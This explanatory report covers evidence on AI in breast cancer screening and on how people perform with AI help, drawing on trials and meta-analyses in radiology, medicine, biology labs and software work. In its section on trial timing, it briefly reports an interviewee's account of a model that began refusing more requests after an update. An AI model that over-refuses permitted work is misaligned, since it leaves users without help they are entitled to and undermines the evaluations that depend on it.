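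### The evidence for American clinics

In MASAI, slightly more than one reader per mammogram with AI did at least as well as two readers without it. American clinics already use only one reader per mammogram, so they need to know whether AI helps that reader. It probably does if two readers are better than one, but supporters of CAD made the same indirect argument from CADET II.

MASAI's reduction in workload doesn't apply to American clinics, because they have no second reading to drop. To save time, an American clinic would need AI to make each reading faster or to clear some mammograms without a radiologist, and MASAI tested neither. The clinic could still use the AI's scores and marks, but the trial can't show how much they help by themselves.

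American radiologists also recall women about five times as often as radiologists in Malmö did, so they may miss fewer cancers that AI could detect. Many of them have far less practice. Many American women are screened every year, which leaves fewer cancers to find each time.

Many American clinics use tomosynthesis, whereas MASAI used ordinary mammograms from one manufacturer's machines. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study of 11,998 women, half of them screened with tomosynthesis, in which radiologists found more cancers with AI. But the comparison group was women screened in earlier years, so it has the weaknesses of any before-and-after comparison.

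No American trial as large as MASAI has reported results yet, and some recent American work is about other uses of AI. UCSF's *How New AI Cuts Breast Cancer Screening Time for High-Risk Women* (2026) describes software that identifies the women most likely to have cancer so that they can have further tests the same day. This could spare them an anxious wait, but a shorter wait does not show that radiologists find more cancers.

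A Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to choose women for an MRI scan after a normal mammogram. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that among women whom AI had rated high-risk, the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high in those who had the scan as in those who did not. This impressive result is mainly evidence that MRI finds cancers that mammograms miss. Comparing AI with another way of choosing the women, such as breast density, would take a different trial.

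The main American test will be PRISM (Pragmatic Randomized Trial of Artificial Intelligence for Screening Mammography). UCLA and UC Davis lead the trial, and the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute funds it, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence*. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence* explains that radiologists will read tomosynthesis examinations with or without an FDA-cleared AI system.

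Registry data in BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence* list an October 2025 start for the PRISM trial, a target of 400,000 women and main results in March 2028. The trial was still recruiting. When radiologists open an examination in the AI group, they will first see a one-page report with the software's overall risk rating. The makers of early CAD told radiologists to read the images first. PRISM will therefore test AI as a busy clinic might well use it, including any harm from seeing the software's rating before reading the images.

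If the women are split evenly between the two groups and cancer is as common as in Lehman's study, each group will include about 1,000 women with cancer, and the margin of error for sensitivity will be about three percentage points. Each group will have only about 140 interval cancers, so PRISM could easily miss a one-fifth reduction in them.

Hannah Milch, who co-leads PRISM, cites the rapid adoption of CAD to show why the trial is needed (UCLA Health, 2026). The timing is better than it was for CAD because researchers are randomising women while many radiologists still work without AI.

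### How the new systems differ from early CAD

| | Early CAD | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the radiologist sees | Two to four marks per woman, nearly all false | A score for every woman, marks for about a quarter | A normal tag for 57%, an alert for about 1% |
| When she sees it | After reading the images | Score before, marks after | Tag before, alert after a normal verdict |
| How many readers | One, or one instead of two | One or two, depending on the score | Two |
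| Data on interval cancers | Registry studies without random assignment | Yes, with random assignment | Not yet |

The newer software improves on early CAD mainly by singling out far fewer healthy women. In Gilbert's study, early CAD marked the mammograms of 64% of healthy women, whereas only about 7% of all women in MASAI had a score of 10. The share of cancers flagged was already high with early CAD, which marked 85% to 94% of the cancers that radiologists could find for themselves. In MASAI's first report, 85% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. One in 14 mammograms with that score showed cancer, which gives a radiologist good reason to look again.

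Progress on the cancers that radiologists miss has been slower. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers. The researchers suspect that the accuracy of software alone may be levelling off, and think the remaining challenge may be how best to combine the software with radiologists.

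Fewer false alarms also made new roles possible. Early CAD could only suggest places to look again. If a score reliably predicts where cancer is rare, programmes can use it to decide which mammograms are worth a second reading, and this produced the 44% reduction in reading workload in MASAI. A programme short of readers might have wanted AI for that reason even if it had not helped radiologists find more cancers, provided they did not miss more.

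The third change is in what researchers measured. MASAI's first report showed a higher detection rate with extra in situ cancers, which is roughly the evidence supporters of CAD had in 2007. Later reports showed that most of the extra cancers were invasive and that interval cancers had not risen by more than 18%. But the trial did not measure deaths, and it had too few interval cancers to show how much the women benefited.

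The software, the workflow and the study design all changed between the early CAD studies and MASAI, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement in results came from the software, or how early CAD would have done with hidden marks, experienced Swedish readers and random assignment. The software also keeps changing. By the time Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, the version they had tested was nearly five years old. The MASAI researchers planned to keep the mammograms and run newer versions on them, which would show how accurate each version is alone but not how radiologists would respond to it.

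## Whether people and AI perform differently together in other tasks

Researchers have compared people, AI and the two together on tasks ranging from spotting fake hotel reviews to laboratory work. In many of these tasks, as in mammography, the AI's score on its own is a poor guide to how well people do with its help. These comparisons are a useful check because the rarity of cancer in screening and the many false marks made by early CAD could make mammography a special case.

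### Beating the person and beating both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses two standards for a team. "Augmentation" means people do better with the AI than without it. "Synergy" means people and AI together do better than either does alone.

A team can easily achieve augmentation without synergy. Suppose a person and a program each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions.

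| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 60 |
| Only the program right | 25 |
| Only the person right | 10 |
| Both wrong | 5 |

Alone, the person scores 70 and the program 85, and they both get the same 60 questions right. She then answers the questions again with the program's answers in front of her, and changes her mind only where they disagree. She accepts 18 of the 25 answers that only the program got right, and keeps her own answer on 4 of the 10 that only she got right. Her score is now 60 + 18 + 4 = 82, which is 12 points higher than before but 3 points lower than the program's.

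To beat the program, she has to correct its wrong answers more often than she rejects its right ones. Here she corrects 4 wrong answers and rejects 7 right ones. If she always knew when to trust the program, she would score 95.

The right standard depends on whether the AI could do the job without a person. Early CAD couldn't, because it marked most healthy women's mammograms, so clinics only needed to know whether radiologists did better with it than without it (augmentation). The same is true wherever the law requires a person to decide. But if the AI could work alone, a team without synergy is less accurate than the better of the two working alone.

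### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and her co-authors pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine results measured on different scales, they used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift an average performer to about the 74th percentile of people working alone. But the teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

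| Type of experiment | Team compared with the better of the two (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

One set of experiments illustrates the last two rows of the table. The AI was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were 55% accurate on the reviews alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI achieved alone.

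Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Another, simpler reason is that when the AI is much better than the person, she has few of its mistakes to correct and many right answers she could wrongly change.

The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages can't predict how a particular system will do. For example, Vaccaro and colleagues found gains when people outperformed the AI, but radiologists gained little from early CAD even though they were far better than the software at telling which women to recall. The average loss may also be slightly exaggerated, because comparing the team with whichever partner scored higher favours a partner that scored well by luck.

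In October 2026 the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published an update in *AutoAnalysis* on generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text or images. They used AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18).

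So the pattern isn't limited to older software. The evidence on synergy is thin, though, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's score when it worked alone. The others couldn't show whether a team did worse than its own AI. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so they may have missed errors.

Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is encouraging for designs like MASAI's, where the software's score determined how many radiologists read a mammogram. But the experiments with divided work may have differed from the rest in other ways that explain the better results.

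### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at why a good AI may not help. The researchers had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Few chest conditions have a definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

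The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Giving the radiologists the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The predictions helped when the AI rated an abnormality as very unlikely, and did harm when the AI's prediction was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that there was no abnormality.

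According to the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came from the same X-ray.

To see why the second mistake matters, suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, which is odds of 1 to 9. A shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four, making them 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI then reports the same increase based on the same shadow. If the radiologist counts this as new evidence, she multiplies by four again and gets 16 to 9, or 64%, when the correct probability is still 31%.

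Giving the AI too little weight would only waste some of its benefit, but double counting can make a radiologist less accurate than she was without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its predictions.

This is a laboratory result, and each radiologist spent an average of only about two hours reading with the AI, so they might do better with practice. The result differs from the mammography experiments in which radiologists followed wrong advice too readily, so designers can't assume that people will always trust AI too much or always too little.

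### People asking chatbots about their symptoms

The gap was much wider in a British experiment with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned people to use one of three models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website.

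| | Share that included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Models in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participants' final answers with a model | under 34.5% |

A little under half of the control group named a relevant condition, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the people with models. The groups were about equal at choosing the right kind of care. The teams therefore failed to achieve even augmentation, although the models had seemed close to perfect at naming conditions.

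The table shows that information was lost in both directions. Participants often left out symptoms, and the first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

Part of the gap comes from comparing two different tasks. The models working alone read a complete, well-written case, while participants had to work out which details mattered. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap". Doctors normally close it by taking a history. In an older study of 80 outpatients, the referral letter and history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66. The models' score of 94.9% therefore doesn't measure how well they would do with a patient's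 own account.

Bean's team also tried a cheaper test in which another language model played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios. Scores on medical exam questions were no better at predicting real people's results.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues thought it was unclear whether higher scores on medical tests would lead to better results with real users.

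### Doctors and students with language models

Professionals have done better with these models, though not always better than the models alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, though GPT-4 did well by itself. In another, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and did not reliably beat the model alone. In the third, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but again the teams were not reliably better than the AI.

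Some gains over unaided work are very large. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease, 85.3% of the students with the model were correct, compared with none of those without it. Students who know little about a speciality have a lot to gain, and a written case gives them all the details to type in. Bean's participants also had the details but often left them out.

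Average accuracy can improve even when help from AI causes new errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on questions about skin conditions, without warning them when they joined that some of the model's answers would be wrong. The model made the doctors more accurate overall but also led some of them to rely on its wrong answers.

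### Novices in a biology laboratory

A chatbot can't do laboratory work alone because it can't physically carry out experiments. Developers and governments nevertheless worry that models could help beginners acquire dangerous skills, partly because the models outperform experts on some written biology tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models' knowledge helps beginners do practical work.

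Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet with or without the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants worked on laboratory tasks for four hours a day with no human guidance. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The trial was too small to show that the models made no difference. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the control group to succeed and 40.4% of those with models. With so few successes, the confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Fenton's team had the same problem with 156 cancers.

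The results were more favourable in a later analysis that combined all the tasks. People with the models were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, and they tended to get further through the steps. The models most likely gave a modest benefit, far smaller than the written tests would suggest.

Participants who had the models came to think them less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

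### Trials take longer than models last

One objection to testing people and AI together is that it is too slow. The software tested in MASAI was nearly five years old when the trial's interval cancer results appeared, and companies now replace language models within months. A model can also change during a trial. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run such studies, and one described a model that began refusing more requests after an update. Companies could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available to researchers, but the results would still be about an old model.

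A study of people and AI working together can be quick when researchers can mark the answers straight away, instead of waiting years for interval cancers. *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated) describes a randomised study from April 2026 in which 101 doctors each worked through six cases, some with GPT-5.4, then the strongest model on the researchers' own test.

People's habits may also change more slowly than the models do. The two reviews by Vaccaro and her colleagues cover very different systems but found similar gains and losses. These results help in deciding what to expect from a new product, but they don't show whether it works.

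### Results that depend on the user

Another objection is that a joint test measures the users as much as the AI, so a hospital with better-trained staff may get a different result. This is true, and the differences can be large. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, a study of AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) found that some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them.

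But this dependence remains when the AI is tested alone, and the test doesn't measure it. It is more sensible to test the system with the people who will use it and to make modest claims about the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state which users, tasks and version of the AI a finding applies to, and treat a single study as evidence about that combination rather than about AI in general.

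*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that researchers should describe how AI changes what people do instead of seeking a single yes-or-no answer. Bean's team learned a lot by reading 30 conversations, but without a control group they would not have known that people did better with a search engine. Description therefore works better as an addition to a comparison than as a replacement for one.

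### AI that will act alone

A standalone test is the right one if AI will work without a person, which Agarwal's results suggest may sometimes be the best way to use it. The test must still resemble the real job. Even a chatbot that advises the public depends on a person to describe the symptoms and act on the advice, and Bean's experiment shows how much can go wrong at both points.

People are often involved in less obvious ways too, which a standalone test leaves out. Someone may choose which cases the AI handles, review cases where its output is uncertain or, as when software replaces a second reader of mammograms, discuss the cases it flags.

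### Today's users and later ones

Joint tests may also understate what people will be able to do with AI once they have more practice. Hong's participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those with the models never uploaded an image for help. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate of risk. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that people often confuse how well users do with a model now and how well they might do after a few more years.

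People working with an AI can be more accurate than the AI alone, so its standalone score isn't an upper limit on their future performance together. In the bird experiment, people reached 90% accuracy with an AI that was 73% accurate. Evaluations could estimate future performance better by including skilled, well-trained users and measuring how much more they benefit from the system than other users do.

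This objection matters more for some decisions than others. A hospital considering a product needs evidence that its own staff will benefit, so a disappointing result with ordinary users is a good reason to wait. A company assessing whether a model is dangerous should be much less reassured by the same result, because the most capable users may come later.

### Testing in stages

Researchers can use both quick standalone tests and trials that take years. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers use cheap automated tests for early warnings about harmful uses and reserve studies with people for the most important scenarios. It also recommends that they publish the scores of people alone, AI alone and the two together, so that anyone could check for augmentation and synergy.

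The same approach could work for useful products. A standalone test can rule out systems that are plainly inaccurate, and a small study with real users can catch failures like the ones Bean's team found. Only the systems that pass both would need a large trial. An organisation can also introduce a system in phases and compare those who have it with those still waiting.

Results from everyday use can show changes in people's behaviour that an experiment lasting a few hours would miss. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced its AI in stages. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but by the second year they rejected 12%.

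Radiologists may have agreed with the AI more often because they learned that it was usually right or because they stopped checking, so growing agreement isn't necessarily good news. Patient deaths did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, but deaths are a crude measure of whether radiologists are missing clots. Monitoring works better when someone independently checks the decisions.

The estimated benefit of an AI assistant can also depend on who reviews the results. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study in real clinics, doctors who reviewed the records judged that the assistant reduced treatment errors by 12.7%. Cheaper automated review by the language model GPT-4.1 gave an estimate of 21.5%.

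### When nobody will work without AI

Monitoring can't replace an early trial if people soon refuse to work without the AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, had this problem with software developers. In early 2025 it randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task and found that experienced developers took 19% longer with it. When METR repeated the experiment later that year, returning developers were 18% faster with AI and new recruits were 4% faster, but both results could have been due to chance.

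The later figures are also probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI, and AI would likely have helped most with those tasks. Others declined to take part. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, among other designs.

Two forum posts, *We need to get serious about uplift studies* and *Cyborg evals*, propose comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. Participants would be easier to find, since nobody would have to give up AI. The results would show whether people do better with the new model than with the old one, but not whether they do better with either than without AI. Elmore and Lee saw the same weakness in approving new mammography software on the grounds that it was no worse than CAD.
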